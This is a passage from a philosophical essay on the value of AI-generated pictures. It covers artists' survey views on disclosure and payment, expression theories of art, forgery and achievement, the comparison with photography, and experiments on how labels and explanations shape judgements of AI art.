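These schemes assume that artists want money. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) analyses answers from 252 practising artists in the United States, taken from a larger survey that Juniper Lovato and colleagues published in 2024. More than 60% were painters or photographers, and the group also included writers and musicians. Among these artists, 81% said that developers should have to disclose in detail what they train on, and 9% were against it.

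They were much less united on what payment would be fair. The survey offered several versions of revenue sharing, combined here:

| What the artist would consider fair | Artists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A share of revenue or profits | 64 | 25.4% |
| No payment, but no use for profit | 56 | 22.2% |
| Would donate their work freely | 50 | 19.8% |
| Rejects every option listed | 25 | 9.9% |
| A flat fee | 22 | 8.7% |
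| No profit needed | 13 | 5.2% |
| No profit for anyone | 12 | 4.8% |
| Something else | 8 | 3.2% |
| A tax on AI | 2 | 0.8% |

Only about a third of respondents chose any kind of payment, including the two who wanted a tax. Slightly more than a quarter asked for no money but objected to anyone else making a profit. A royalty would not satisfy them, because they want the commercial use stopped. Another fifth would give their work away. Any scheme that paid everyone on the same terms would therefore suit only a minority.

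Some respondents also had mixed opinions of AI. About 61% saw the models as a threat to art workers and 46% saw them as a positive development for art, with 55 of the 252 holding both views. The most common combination of answers, given by only 18 people, was to see AI as both a threat and a good thing, to want disclosure, to claim ownership of generated pictures in one's own style, and to offer one's work for free. People can be willing to share their work and still want to know who uses it.

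This group was much friendlier to AI than the professionals Jiang and colleagues surveyed later, 99% of whom disliked it. The difference may come from who answered, what happened to artists' work between the surveys, or how the researchers asked. Asking about "fair" compensation also doesn't show what people would accept if a company offered it. An artist who chose in a survey to donate their work might reconsider after learning that a picture library had sold the same work for millions. The result on disclosure is harder to dismiss, because the majority is so large and people can want disclosure whatever they think about money. Disclosure would also have to come before payment, since no collecting society or fund can pay for particular pictures without knowing which ones a company used.

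### What payment would repair

Payment deals best with free-riding. The two illustrators each lose £10,000 a year, but only one of them made drawings that helped train the generator. If the company had paid a fair price for those drawings, that illustrator would be no worse off than the other. Both would have lost work, as the weavers did, to a competitor that had paid its costs. Payment is a real improvement for someone who mainly objects to companies getting rich on unpaid work, and even a small payment acknowledges that the work was worth something.

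Paying artists for the use of their work in training would not bring back lost commissions. A payment based on the contents of the training data bears no relation to what an artist has lost; the payment might be $100 and the loss £10,000. A charge on every generated picture could protect some commissions, but only by making pictures more expensive, even for charities and role-playing groups that could never have hired an illustrator. A legislature might decide to do that, but its aim would be to protect a profession rather than to pay people for what a company took.

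Paying artists afterwards is also not the same as having their permission. If my neighbour rides my bicycle every night without asking and then leaves me £5, the money may cover the wear on the tyres, but I can still say that I would have refused. About a quarter of the artists in Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein's analysis would apparently say the same about commercial use. The best remedy for them is an effective way to refuse before training starts, but that is of limited use against models already trained on their pictures. A company could offer those artists more money or stop selling the older models, but so far the courts have not made any image-generator company do either.

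## The view that art's value lies in one person expressing something to another

Consent and fair pay would not satisfy someone who thinks a picture is worth less when no person is expressing anything through it. To isolate this complaint, Julia Minarik, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Toronto, compares two red canvases that look exactly alike in *Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025). A human painter made RedH, and an image generator made RedAI. Her example follows one by the American philosopher Arthur Danto, who used red squares to argue that an artwork need not differ materially from an ordinary object. Visitors have no reason to prefer either canvas until the curator tells them which is which. Minarik then finds that RedAI has lost something, and asks whether this is just prejudice.

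The expression view holds that art's value depends on one person conveying feeling or thought to another. Suppose a friend writes you a letter of condolence, and a company's mailing software happens to produce one with the same words. You learn that somebody is sorry for you only from the friend's letter. This view is narrower than the idea that people often have good reason to care where a thing came from, which also explains why a perfect counterfeit banknote is still a counterfeit. A painter may also have put in effort and skill that a generator didn't, but that is a separate reason to prefer the painter's work.

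### Passing on a feeling, or finding one out

The Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy, in *What is Art?* (1897), thought that real art differs from counterfeit art by being infectious, meaning that the audience comes to share what the artist felt. Art passes on feelings as speech passes on thoughts. Tolstoy's example is a boy who has met a wolf and tells people about it, describing the wood, his own carefree mood, and how close the wolf came. If he feels the fear again as he tells the story, and his listeners feel it too, the story is art. It is still art if he invented the meeting, provided he has often been afraid of wolves. Tolstoy would not count a mere scream as art, even if it frightened people, because an artist passes the feeling on deliberately.

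Tolstoy holds that art is more infectious when the feeling is individual, the artist conveys it clearly and, above all, the artist is sincere. He thinks that people resist when they sense that an artist feels nothing and is only trying to affect them, however clever the technique. In *Growing the Image*, Young and Terrone (2024) see no reason to think that image generators have any mental states. If they are right, a viewer frightened by a generated picture of a wolf shares that fear with nobody, and Tolstoy would call the picture a counterfeit.

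The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1938), in *The Principles of Art*, described almost the opposite order of events. An artist begins by feeling disturbed without being able to say by what. The artist finds out what the feeling is by expressing it, and making it clear brings some relief. Collingwood reports a painter's remark that people paint a thing in order to see it, because they don't know what it is like until they have painted it.

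This rules out planning the emotional effect in advance. A joiner knows what table to make before cutting the wood, and a hack who wants an audience to weep knows the effect before choosing the means. Collingwood called both craft. He denied that planning and skill are what make something art, though he accepted that art can involve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood’s Aesthetics* gives opera as a case where he knew it needed plenty of both.

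Describing a feeling isn't enough either, because a description only says what kind of feeling it is. A poet who calls something "dreadful" has only categorized the fear, when the point was to express this particular fear, which may never come again. If you want to arouse a standard emotion, Collingwood says, you should "make your kings very royal, your soldiers very soldierly" and your cottages very cottagesque. That could almost describe what an image generator does with a short prompt.

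Tolstoy and Collingwood could judge the same generated picture differently. Suppose a woman whose father has just died types "an empty kitchen at dawn", looks at four pictures, and keeps the one that makes her cry. She shows it to her brothers, who cry too. Tolstoy would have to call this art, because she has lived through the feeling and deliberately passed it on, and his definition doesn't require her to make the picture by hand. It might be weak art, since the kitchen could be anyone's. Collingwood would call it craft at best, because she knew what she felt, described it, and got a picture that matched.

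Now suppose she rejects twenty pictures of kitchens because each is too peaceful, and in doing so realises she is angry with her father. Collingwood would have to take her more seriously, because she is finding out what she feels. He might still hesitate, since he thought painting a subject gives a person far more than only looking at it, and choosing among finished pictures is closer to looking. If her brothers felt nothing when they saw the picture she chose, it would fail Tolstoy's test. Collingwood could still count it as expression, though he thought artists need an audience's response to be sure they have succeeded.

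Both theories give a reason to prefer RedH to RedAI. For Collingwood, a painting records the painter's experience of making it, which viewers try to relive. RedAI records no such experience. But both theories exclude much human work as well, so they give little reason to prefer RedH if its painter was bored and needed the rent money. Tolstoy thought most artists who worked for the upper classes were driven by greed or vanity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Collingwood counted most of Shakespeare as amusement, though he allowed that a play could contain both amusement and art.

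This may be part of why theories that define art as expression have largely fallen out of favour, as Collins observes in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression*. The expression view is more plausible as an account of one thing people value in art, which human-made pictures can also lack.

### What a generator doesn't do

Minarik begins by arguing that when we call a picture creative, we are saying something about how it was made. We mean that its maker explored, chose a direction without just following instructions or acting at random, and had some insight that there was something worth finding. Viewers rarely see this process, so they infer it from the picture by asking what they would have had to do to make it. That is why a strong chess player can admire a brilliant move that means nothing to someone who doesn't know the game.

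Working backwards from a generated picture to how it was made gives the wrong answer. Minarik's example is an imitation Polaroid from DALL-E 3. To make the picture themselves, a person would need an old camera and cold weather, which gives the print its blue-green tint, and would have to bend one corner. The generator did none of this. It made the picture by removing noise from noise, which no person can do, so Minarik thinks people learn less from the picture about what they could do themselves.

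This part of the argument seems too strong. A painter can notice how the light falls in a generated picture and use the same arrangement on canvas. Chess players study moves that computers found in ways no human could follow. Minarik's other explanation is better. People build a shared world by trying things out and showing one another what they have found, and enjoy one another's excitement. A generator takes no pleasure in what it produces and can't feel that its output is worth finding. This view is close to Tolstoy's but covers more than emotion, and would explain why people can value a cheerful abstract pattern as one person's discovery. Minarik's conclusion is also modest. It concerns present-day AI, some of which may be creative to a degree, and it could change if people came to treat AI systems as members of their community.

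In *There's no such thing as AI art*, the philosopher Derek Matravers expects that fairly knowledgeable judges would rank AI imitations of Titian, Vivaldi or Agatha Christie about as highly as the originals. Someone who looks at a painting only for its beauty may not need to know who made it, but Matravers argues that art also connects people to another mind through the artist's deliberate decisions. An AI lacks the stake that a human artist has in each decision, so its work can be beautiful but has no meaning of the kind people look for in art.

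A portrait painter who gives a rich sitter a cruel mouth may lose the fee, and has made a judgement about the sitter that other people can dispute. If a generator produces the same mouth, nobody has judged the sitter. The difference lies in the painter's intention rather than the risk, because an artist who draws an equally cruel mouth on an envelope and throws it away risks nothing but still means it. A person who exhibits a generated portrait under their own name may mean it too, and risks their reputation. The argument therefore shows that the generator isn't an author, but not that its user can't be one.

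*Artificial Creativity and the Incomplete Aesthetic Experience* (2024) starts from the premise that a work's aesthetic value is inseparable from the experience of it. That experience must be complete, unified and correct, and it is complete only if it includes a relation to somebody's intention. The paper argues that AI images lack this relation, so the experience of them is incomplete and they have less aesthetic value than human works.

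Requiring the experience to be correct would explain why a viewer who mistakes RedAI for a painter's work hasn't found the same value in it. Similarly, someone who treasures a forged love letter has real feelings but is wrong about what they are responding to. The last step of the argument is weaker, because a complete experience of a dull watercolour may be worth less than an incomplete experience of a dazzling generated picture. At most, the argument shows that the human picture is better when the two are otherwise equal, as RedH and RedAI are.

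### Pictures without an author

Formalists think a work's value lies in what people can see or hear in it, so they would say the two canvases are worth the same. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley, a leading critic of appeals to artists' intentions, defined music without mentioning composers' minds, as *Recognizing Human Action* points out. The same essay acknowledges that people can admire the look of a painting even when they know an animal made it.

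The formalists are right about colour, balance and much else, but they have trouble explaining a work like *Unfinished Painting*, which Keith Haring left incomplete as a comment on AIDS. If a generator broke off early and produced an identical picture, the bare part would not be a comment on anything. A formalist can reply that Haring's reason belongs to his biography and not to his art. But that would mean most of what moves people about the painting has nothing to do with art, which is hard to believe.

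Viewers can also find meaning that nobody put there. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI-generated texts get their literary meaning from what an imagined author could have intended by them. The same might be true of pictures. *Art, Intention, and Everyday Psychology*, which defends paying attention to intentions, distinguishes actual painters from the artists viewers postulate. Even Collingwood didn't think a work had one meaning for its audience to extract. He enjoyed T. S. Eliot's poem *Sweeney Among the Nightingales* for years before he worked out what was happening in it.

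A person may gain a lot from interpreting RedAI, and some interpretations may fit it better than others, but they can't learn from it what anyone felt. Collingwood was perhaps wrong about Eliot's feelings, but RedAI has no author whose feelings a viewer could be right or wrong about. Whether this matters depends on what the viewer wants. Someone who simply enjoys interpreting the work, as people enjoy finding faces in clouds, loses nothing if it has no author.

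Rain on a roof can sound lovely although no one composed it, and an AI-generated picture of a mountain can please the eye much as a real mountain does. But people seldom take rain for a message. Minarik observes that when people dig up a decorated pot, they can see that wind and water didn't make it and that somebody must have. A generated picture can also look like somebody's work, even if nobody meant anything by it. That may be why people feel let down by some AI pictures but not by sunsets.

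### Paul Freeman's photocopier

People can also use a generator to express something of their own. In Canada, Calgary Public Library's *2026 Creative in Residence* (2026) advertised a ten-week residency for an artist who used AI as "a collaborative partner in artistic creation and expression". The plan angered many local artists before anyone had seen the work. The library chose Paul Freeman, who had been making art for about thirty years.

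Freeman began with photocopiers. In the 1990s he arranged collages on the glass, divided the result into a grid and enlarged each part, repeating this until the picture could fill a wall. Some of these works put floral borders around pictures of animals killed on the road. Freeman liked the odd marks the machines introduced. Heer (2026), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, describes how Freeman used an image generator at the library in much the same way. Freeman divided a small picture into four and slowly expanded each part, using software that he had AI systems, mostly Anthropic's Claude, write for him. The finished pieces have about a billion pixels each, according to Calgary Public Library's *Using AI as a Collaborative Tool to Create Artwork*, roughly 500 times as many as a standard computer monitor.

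Heer saw part of one, a surreal close-up of insects, and thought it was plainly by the same mind as the earlier work. This is the impression of one visitor, who had studied Freeman's portfolio and then talked with him for over an hour, but Freeman's account of his method supports it. In LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary Public Library’s AI artist’s controversial residency draws to a close* (2026), he complains that the model "always wants to go to the middle" and produce stock photos. He describes his work as a game in which he approves and rejects parts of a picture until he gets to the margins. Collingwood made much the same complaint about cottagesque cottages.

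Freeman also has something to convey. He wants people to look properly at creatures they find ugly, and perhaps to love them. Tolstoy thought an artist could pass on this kind of feeling, and his test would be whether visitors to the library came to share it.

The photocopier is the best argument for treating the new pictures as Freeman's own. Like the generator, it added things he hadn't planned, and it would be odd to say the collages expressed nothing for that reason. But the copier distorted a collage that Freeman had laid out himself, whereas a generator can supply an insect's legs, the shine on its back and the leaf it sits on. Freeman says that AI is "just paint", which understates what the generator adds, because paint doesn't supply the form of the insect. His comparison with sailing is better, because a sailor can use the wind to get somewhere even though the wind has no purpose.

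(Freeman also accepts that theft may play a part in how companies build these models, but that is a separate complaint.)

### How much must answer to a person's choices

Young and Terrone compare making pictures with Midjourney to gardening. A gardener chooses what to sow and where to prune, then sees what grows before deciding what to do next. They argue that this control, though weak, is enough for gardeners and people who write prompts to leave a personal stamp on the result. A painter can make a sunflower fill exactly a third of the canvas, but Young and Terrone thought someone using Midjourney could not. Freeman's software already weakens that contrast, since he can change one section and leave the rest alone. The comparison is still useful because gardens vary in how much they express the gardener, from those someone has worked on for twenty years, which can do so clearly, to those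 grown from a scattered packet of seeds, which express little.

Relying on luck doesn't rule out creativity. Helliwell's *Can AI create with flair* discusses the philosopher Berys Gaut's example of an artist who knocks a pot of paint onto a canvas. Gaut says that even if the result is beautiful, the artist hasn't been creative, because it was pure luck. But he allows "the skilful use of chance", so an artist who notices what is good in an accident and builds on it can take some credit. A writer for Aesthetics for Birds, a website about the philosophy of art, similarly gives people who use image generators credit for writing the prompt and for choosing among the generated images, as photographers do when they take many pictures and show only a few.

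An AI-made picture is hardest to see as its user's expression when the prompt is a single line. Someone who asks for "a watercolour of a London street" chooses the subject and the medium but leaves the shops, the weather and the passers-by to the model. If a viewer asks why there is a woman in a green coat, the user can only say that the model included her and she looked all right. The picture is full of detail, but it conveys little about the user that wasn't already in the prompt.

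Choosing one of four pictures is roughly equivalent to answering two yes-or-no questions, while someone who spends months choosing one of four versions for each of 1,000 sections in effect answers 2,000. These numbers are invented, but the number of choices a person makes does limit how much of a picture can reflect that person. The count doesn't measure expression. A person could make all 1,000 choices at random, and a haiku can convey a lot in a few syllables because the poet chose every one.

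Revising an image for months doesn't guarantee that it expresses anything either, since the person may only be asking for a nicer sky. The woman who rejected twenty kitchens made far fewer choices, but each concerned what she felt about her father.

An artist can express something through a picture without choosing everything in it, as long as they choose what its meaning depends on. Vlaad describes Anna Ridler's *Mosaic Virus*, in which AI-generated tulips show more signs of disease as the price of bitcoin rises. The work recalls the Dutch tulip craze of the seventeenth century, when people prized flowers that a virus had discoloured. Ridler could make this point about speculation without choosing the shape of each petal. Vlaad also discusses artists who write prompts to bring out a model's biases. A short prompt can express a thought in this way because the artist wants people to see what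 the model gets wrong.

The expression view therefore gives a reason to value a picture less when nobody directed the parts that matter. This applies to RedAI if its user typed a few words and took whatever came out. It doesn't make RedAI worthless or settle whether RedAI is art. Matravers would say that a picture without intention isn't art, while Vlaad thinks it makes more sense to call popular AI images bad art.

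How much the loss matters depends on what the picture is for. It is serious in a memorial, or in a drawing a child gives to a parent, because their point is that a particular person made them for someone. A role-playing group can enjoy a generated portrait of a character without wanting to know anyone's feelings about it, and the loss may be close to nothing on a cereal box.

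## Whether the way a picture was made changes its worth

A picture's history might affect its value even for someone who doesn't look to art for contact with another mind. Painting it may have taken admirable skill, or its maker may have wronged somebody in making it, and that wrong might count against the picture itself. Philosophers worked out most of the arguments about skill in a debate about forgery, long before image generators existed.

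### Fake Vermeers and a speeded-up piano

After the First World War, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren thought critics had failed to recognize his genius. He decided to forge a Vermeer, wait for the critics to praise it and then announce that he had painted it. He collected old canvases, crushed his own lapis lazuli and used only badger-hair brushes, so that no modern bristle could stick in the paint and give him away. In 1937 a leading authority called his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* Vermeer's masterpiece. The forgery made so much money that van Meegeren kept quiet and went on to forge more than a dozen old masters. He confessed only when he was tried for selling a national treasure to the enemy, after one of the paintings turned up in Hermann Göring's collection. Some critics still refused to believe him, as the philosopher Denis Dutton recounts in *Artistic Crimes* (1979).

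Because the confession didn't alter the paint, the writer Arthur Koestler thought that anyone who turns against such a picture is confused or a snob. In a 1965 essay, the philosopher Alfred Lessing largely agreed that a forgery can be as beautiful as an original, but he thought it lacked originality. Vermeer's way of painting was new in the seventeenth century, but painting that way in the 1930s added nothing to the history of art. In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Irvin (2007) gives two objections. If Georges Braque had sold one of his Cubist paintings as a Picasso, it would have been a forgery even though its style was up to date. And many honest artists borrow old styles on purpose.

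Lessing's complaint applies equally to generated and hand-painted pictures in Vermeer's style. It gives no reason to rank AI pictures below human imitations, or to fault a generated picture that looks unlike any earlier picture.

Dutton argues instead that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. In his example, a man called Smith is thrilled by the speed and control of a new recording of Liszt's piano studies. A friend then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sounds are the same. Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because Smith thought he was hearing something a person had done with ten fingers.

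Dutton thinks every art involves a performance of this kind, even if the audience sees only the result. Fifteenth-century Italian painters of the Madonna had to follow a rule that her robe be some shade of red and her cloak blue, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and toned it down with grey, while Filippino Lippi covered the robe with the cloak. A viewer who has never heard of the rule can enjoy the colours but will miss how the painters dealt with it.

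Other philosophers have gone further. Gregory Currie, in *An Ontology of Art* (1989), identifies a work with a type of action, in which someone arrives at a certain arrangement by a certain route. David Davies, in *Art as Performance* (2004), holds that the work is the artist's performance and that the canvas gives us access to it. On either theory, Minarik's two red canvases would be different works if their makers produced them in different ways. But people who say they love a painting usually seem to mean the thing on the wall. The argument about AI is compatible with that view, because it depends only on Dutton's more modest claim that understanding a work includes knowing what somebody did to make it.

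### What the person at the keyboard has done

On this view, an AI picture isn't a fraud as long as people know what it is. Dutton says that if engineers routinely sped up recordings and everyone knew it, listeners would praise the record company for its "marvellous tempo-engineering" and stop crediting the pianist with the speed. A generated picture sold as hand-painted shares the fault of a forgery, even if it imitates nobody. According to *AI Art is Theft*, it wasn't clear whether the judges who awarded Jason Allen his prize in Colorado fully understood what Midjourney was. Any judge who thought Allen had painted the light in the picture's great round window was admiring something he hadn't done.

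Suppose two people exhibit similar pictures of a knight in wet armour at dusk. One painted it, and had to learn how wet metal reflects a darkening sky and which highlights to leave out. The other chose the subject, typed "knight in wet armour at dusk" into a generator, and liked the first result. The second picture also depends on skill, but that skill belongs to the engineers who built the generator and the many painters whose work it was trained on.

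This also affects which words of praise make sense. Dutton discusses a case from the American philosopher John Dewey, in which people enjoy an object as a primitive carving and then learn that it is an accident of nature. They can still call it jagged or fragile, and perhaps graceful, but not economical or witty. A painter who suggests a hand in three strokes is economical because the painter could have used thirty and saw that three were enough. If a generator produces the same hand from a one-line prompt, nobody decided to leave anything out. The philosopher Kendall Walton made a similar point about the Grand Canyon. A believer may see it as God's work, but for an all-powerful being the result is "too easy to be impressive".

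People can enjoy things no one made, such as the Grand Canyon. According to the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), information about how someone made a work, including the skill it took, increases non-experts' understanding and interest more than it increases their pleasure. That fits Dutton's remark that one can admire a work without particularly enjoying it. Someone who wants a pleasant picture to hang at home may have little reason to care how hard it was to make.

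A common objection is that effort isn't merit, since a painter can spend ten years on a dull picture. Dutton can accept this, because an achievement requires success as well as work. In a more difficult case from Irvin, a painter who is losing her sight works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the rest of the canvas. Critics admire the painting but have always been puzzled by a mismatch of style between two passages. Her eyesight explains the mismatch, and people who learn about it may admire her more and blame her less, but Irvin sees no reason to think this makes the painting any better.

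Dutton might answer that only the difficulties of the art itself count, and not the artist's private troubles. Irvin doubts that he can, because one of Dutton's own examples is a painter whose patron, a duke, suddenly insists on adding his hunting dogs to the family portrait. But the dogs would make the portrait harder for anyone to compose, while the other painter's eyesight made an ordinary task harder for her. Dutton could count the first kind of difficulty and leave out the second.

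That reply preserves much of his theory, but it also helps defenders of AI. If we judge a picture by how well it solves a problem that anyone would have faced, a generated portrait may unite the duke, the duchess and six hounds as well as a painted one. A critic can object that no person found the solution, so it is nobody's achievement. This is plausible, but the objection is about who deserves credit and doesn't make the composition any worse.

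Users of generators can also show skills that painters don't need. One is bringing out a model's biases on purpose, which Vlaad calls "bias-prompting". Another is steering the model away from stock photos, as Freeman did. Both require the artist to know how the model behaves and to get something from it that other people wouldn't.

One way to judge such skill is to ask whether ten people, given the same generator and a free afternoon, could each make something as good. If they all could, the picture is weak evidence of skill. If a newer model can later produce it from a one-line prompt, the original user may still deserve credit, just as a mountaineer deserves credit for climbing a peak before it had a cable car. But the test depends on facts that viewers can't see. A picture that took months may look just like one made from a one-sentence prompt, and people will reasonably assume it was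 made that way unless the artist tells them otherwise.

False information about one picture can also mislead people about others. Van Meegeren gave his figures heavy-lidded, hollow eyes, which Irvin says were more typical of photographs of 1930s celebrities than of Vermeer. Critics took the eyes for a feature of Vermeer's style, and probably liked the paintings more because they suited the taste of the time. Someone who learns about 1920s photography from unlabelled generated pictures could make similar mistakes. This is a good reason to label generated pictures, however beautiful they are.

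### The comparison with photography

In 1865, an anonymous critic complained that photography was confusing people about the nature of fine art. Unlike any mechanical process, the critic wrote, art was "the expression of man's delight in God's work". Goetze quotes the passage in *AI Art is Theft* to warn against dismissing new kinds of art. One reviewer thought wallpaper in its earliest stage was more finished than a Monet. Vera Molnar, who began using computer algorithms in her art in the 1960s, also faced early criticism. Silk also uses the example of the camera to ask why some arts may rely on technology and others may not.

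The comparison with photography works well for skill. Critics judged photographers as failed painters, and by that standard a photographer who can't draw has achieved very little. Later viewers learned to look for other things, such as the choice of light and the moment of pressing the shutter. Dutton says airbrushes and electric stage lighting also changed what counts as an achievement without making achievement irrelevant. Most photographs, such as a snapshot of a parking ticket, are still not achievements, but that doesn't count against the best photographers. The same could be true of AI pictures.

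Critics were wrong about photography, but that is only weak evidence that critics of AI art are wrong now. People remember the case because photography came to be accepted as art. Critics in the 1950s also sneered at paint-by-numbers kits, which let anyone fill in a landscape, and hardly anyone now thinks the kits produced great art.

A camera also leaves more to its user than a generator does. To photograph a heron catching a fish, somebody has to find a heron, choose where to stand, wait, and press the button at the right moment. A person using a generator can type "heron catching a fish" and let the model supply the bird, the water and the moment. The difference is smaller when a phone picks the sharpest of twenty frames by itself, or when an artist like Freeman works on a generated picture piece by piece, but it remains large in ordinary use.

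A photograph of a heron catching a fish is also evidence that the catch happened, which no painting can be. This helped people see photographers as doing a different job from painters. A generated picture can look like a photograph without recording anything, or like an oil painting without anyone having handled paint. Viewers are then likely to judge it by the standards of the older art and give the user too much credit.

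(Cameras also worked without copying painters' pictures first, but that belongs to the moral case against training.)

Goetze mentions two sporting comparisons for Allen's prize. Using a generator might be like racing in a low-drag swimsuit, or like taking a bus to the finish of a marathon. In a painting competition, entering a picture made from a one-line prompt is surely like taking the bus, because the entrant has skipped what the competition was meant to test. In a competition for generated pictures, every entrant has used a generator, so the judges have to look for something else.

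### Whether unfair training makes the picture worse

A runner who wins a marathon in stolen shoes has done wrong, and the shop can demand its money, but the runner still covered the distance. Someone who thinks that scraping wrongs artists has to decide whether it is more like stealing the shoes or more like taking a bus for part of the race, which would mean the runner hadn't covered the distance.

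Philosophers disagree about whether a moral flaw can ever be an artistic one. Oscar Wilde wrote in the preface to *The Picture of Dorian Gray* that books are well written or badly written, and "that is all." On this view, which philosophers call autonomism, a moral flaw never makes a work worse as art. Berys Gaut argues in *The Ethical Criticism of Art* (1998) that a work that displays a morally bad attitude is always worse to that extent, though its other merits may outweigh the flaw. A painting that invites people to enjoy a flogging could still be great, but the invitation would count against it.

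Noël Carroll, in *Moderate Moralism* (1996), holds that moral flaws can make a work worse by stopping the audience from responding in the way the work depends on. His example is Bret Easton Ellis's novel *American Psycho*, a satire that fails with readers who are too disgusted by the violence to find it funny.

Gaut's and Carroll's arguments concern the attitudes a work expresses and the responses it invites. Scraping is a wrong a company committed in building the tool, and a generated picture of a bowl of pears doesn't invite anyone to approve of it. So even Gaut's view, the strictest of the three, gives no reason to think the picture is worse because of how the company got its training data.

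The two kinds of flaw can overlap. If a film crew kills a horse to get a shot of it falling down a flight of stairs, the wrong is visible on screen, and anyone who enjoys the scene is enjoying the sight of that wrong. Something similar may happen with a generated picture in Greg Rutkowski's style, at least for viewers who recognise the style and know that the user typed his name to get it. The garbled Getty watermarks in early Stable Diffusion pictures were a more literal case, and they made those pictures look worse.

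Biased training data can also affect what a picture expresses. Aesthetics for Birds points out that the 650 pages of E. H. Gombrich's *The Story of Art* include only one female artist, Käthe Kollwitz, and that men's classic pictures of mothers rarely convey what being a mother is like. A model trained on that tradition might give every mother the same untroubled face. Gaut could count that against the picture if it amounts to a demeaning view of women. Paying for the training data wouldn't fix the bias. A model trained only on paintings old enough to be out of copyright wouldn't wrong any living artist, but it might well be more biased.

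If a scraped model and a licensed one produced exactly the same picture of a harbour from the same prompt, the only relevant difference would be whether the training was fair. The licensed picture would be no better, because it would have the same composition, express no better attitude and show no more skill on its user's part. A person may still have a good reason to buy only the licensed one because of what the purchase would support, just as they may refuse a coat made by forced labour even if it is as warm as another.

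The comparison is less simple for someone who accepts Davies's theory, because if the work is a performance, a wrong committed during the performance is part of the work. But the relevant performance is the artist's, and the company scraped its pictures before the user of the scraped model typed anything, so both users did the same thing. If one of them had chosen the scraped model to spite Rutkowski, the spite would be part of what that user did. In most cases, though, unfair training is like the theft of the shoes, a wrong committed outside the performance.

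Sometimes using a model trained on scraped work contributes to an artwork's meaning. *AI, art and morality*, a paper from the University of Cambridge, considers how biased algorithms, data extraction and environmental costs can affect whether people find AI art valuable, and when choosing the technology can be artistically valuable despite these moral flaws. An artist might, for example, fill a gallery with generated family photographs to make visitors think about whose albums the model learned from. The exhibition would lose much of its force with a licensed model. The artist Adam Cole also seeks to subvert the limits of generative AI in video works such as *Kiss/Crash*, as he explains in the summary of the 2025 talk *The Perfect Use Of An Imperfect Medium*. Even if a scraped model makes the gallery exhibition better art, the exhibition can still be unfair to the people whose photographs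 trained the model, who would have whatever complaint they had before.

### What people think after reading how generators work

Carroll's view also leaves open the possibility that people who know about the training can't enjoy the picture as they otherwise would. Experiments can test this. *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art* (Bara, Ramsey and Cross, 2025) reports three experiments on how knowledge of the technology affects people's opinions. Each experiment had 100 participants, according to Ionela Bara's Scientific American article *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (2026).

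In the first, participants saw 20 landscapes and 20 portraits that DALL-E 3 had made in the style of Joaquín Sorolla, a Spanish Impressionist. They rated how much the pictures appealed to them and how morally acceptable it was to use AI to make such pictures, to earn money or prestige from them, and to call them art. Half of the participants first read a short text explaining that the system learns from a large set of art images with descriptions, such as the artist's name, and then makes new images from written prompts. Both groups could tell from the questions that AI was involved, so the comparison shows the effect of the explanation and not just of the word "AI".

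People who had read the text found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone stood to gain money or acclaim from them. Accounts differ on whether they also liked the pictures less. Bara writes in Scientific American that aesthetic appeal "did not change", and concludes that the information made people think about ethics and not aesthetics. But the abstract of the study by Bara and colleagues and the summary of an earlier conference talk, *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, both report that the information reduced aesthetic appeal as well as moral acceptability. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on liking. It is safest to rely only on the moral result, which all three accounts report.

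That result is also hard to interpret, because the text didn't cover permission or payment and would be just as true of a licensed model. Some readers may have guessed that the artists hadn't agreed, while others may have thought it wrong for users to gain money and prestige by doing so little. Sorolla died in 1923, so the pictures can't have taken any commissions from him. A clearer experiment would show everyone the same pictures and explanation, then tell half of them that the artists had agreed and been paid.

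In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that some of the AI pictures had won praise, sold or appeared in exhibitions. Bara had expected such success to make the pictures seem more acceptable, as prestige often does, but it made no clear difference.

The third experiment measured quick associations in people who had not read the explanation. They saw Impressionist pictures, some by humans and some by AI, with labels such as "AI art" and "good", and pressed a button only when the picture matched the labels. Bara and colleagues found no reliable tendency to link human art with good qualities or AI art with bad ones. Bara infers in Scientific American that people learn their moral resistance to AI art over time. The experiments don't quite show this, since none followed anyone over time, and people can hold a firm opinion that doesn't show up in a fast button-pressing task.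 The experiments do suggest that reading a few sentences about how a generator works can make people less comfortable with someone profiting from its pictures.

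## What changes when people believe that AI made a picture

Bara's participants could all tell that AI had made the pictures they were rating. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, researchers can run a label experiment, in which people judge the same work after hearing either that a human made it or that an AI did. Most of these experiments involve some lying about who made the work.

### One picture, two labels

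In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people online 30 paintings, all made by AI on the website Artbreeder. Each painting was labelled "human-created" or "AI-created", at random for each person. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked each painting and how beautiful, profound and valuable they thought it was.

Suppose a painting of a lake gets an average rating of 3.4 from people who think a person painted it and 3.1 from people who think AI did. Both groups rated the same painting, so apart from chance, the difference must come from what they believed. If the researchers had compared human-made paintings with generated ones, the gap might only have shown that the human-made paintings they chose were better.

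Some experiments do this less strictly. In the first of five studies in *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave each painting the same label for everyone, so the forty "human" paintings could have been better than the forty "AI" ones. To check, the researchers had 62 other people rate the paintings without labels, and the two sets scored about the same. That makes a difference in quality less likely, though swapping the labels would have been safer.

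Someone who sees a picture labeled "AI-created" may conclude that it took seconds to make, that nobody meant anything by it, or that a company scraped artists' work to produce it. Even a well-designed label experiment measures the combined effect of these beliefs, so it can't show which one matters.

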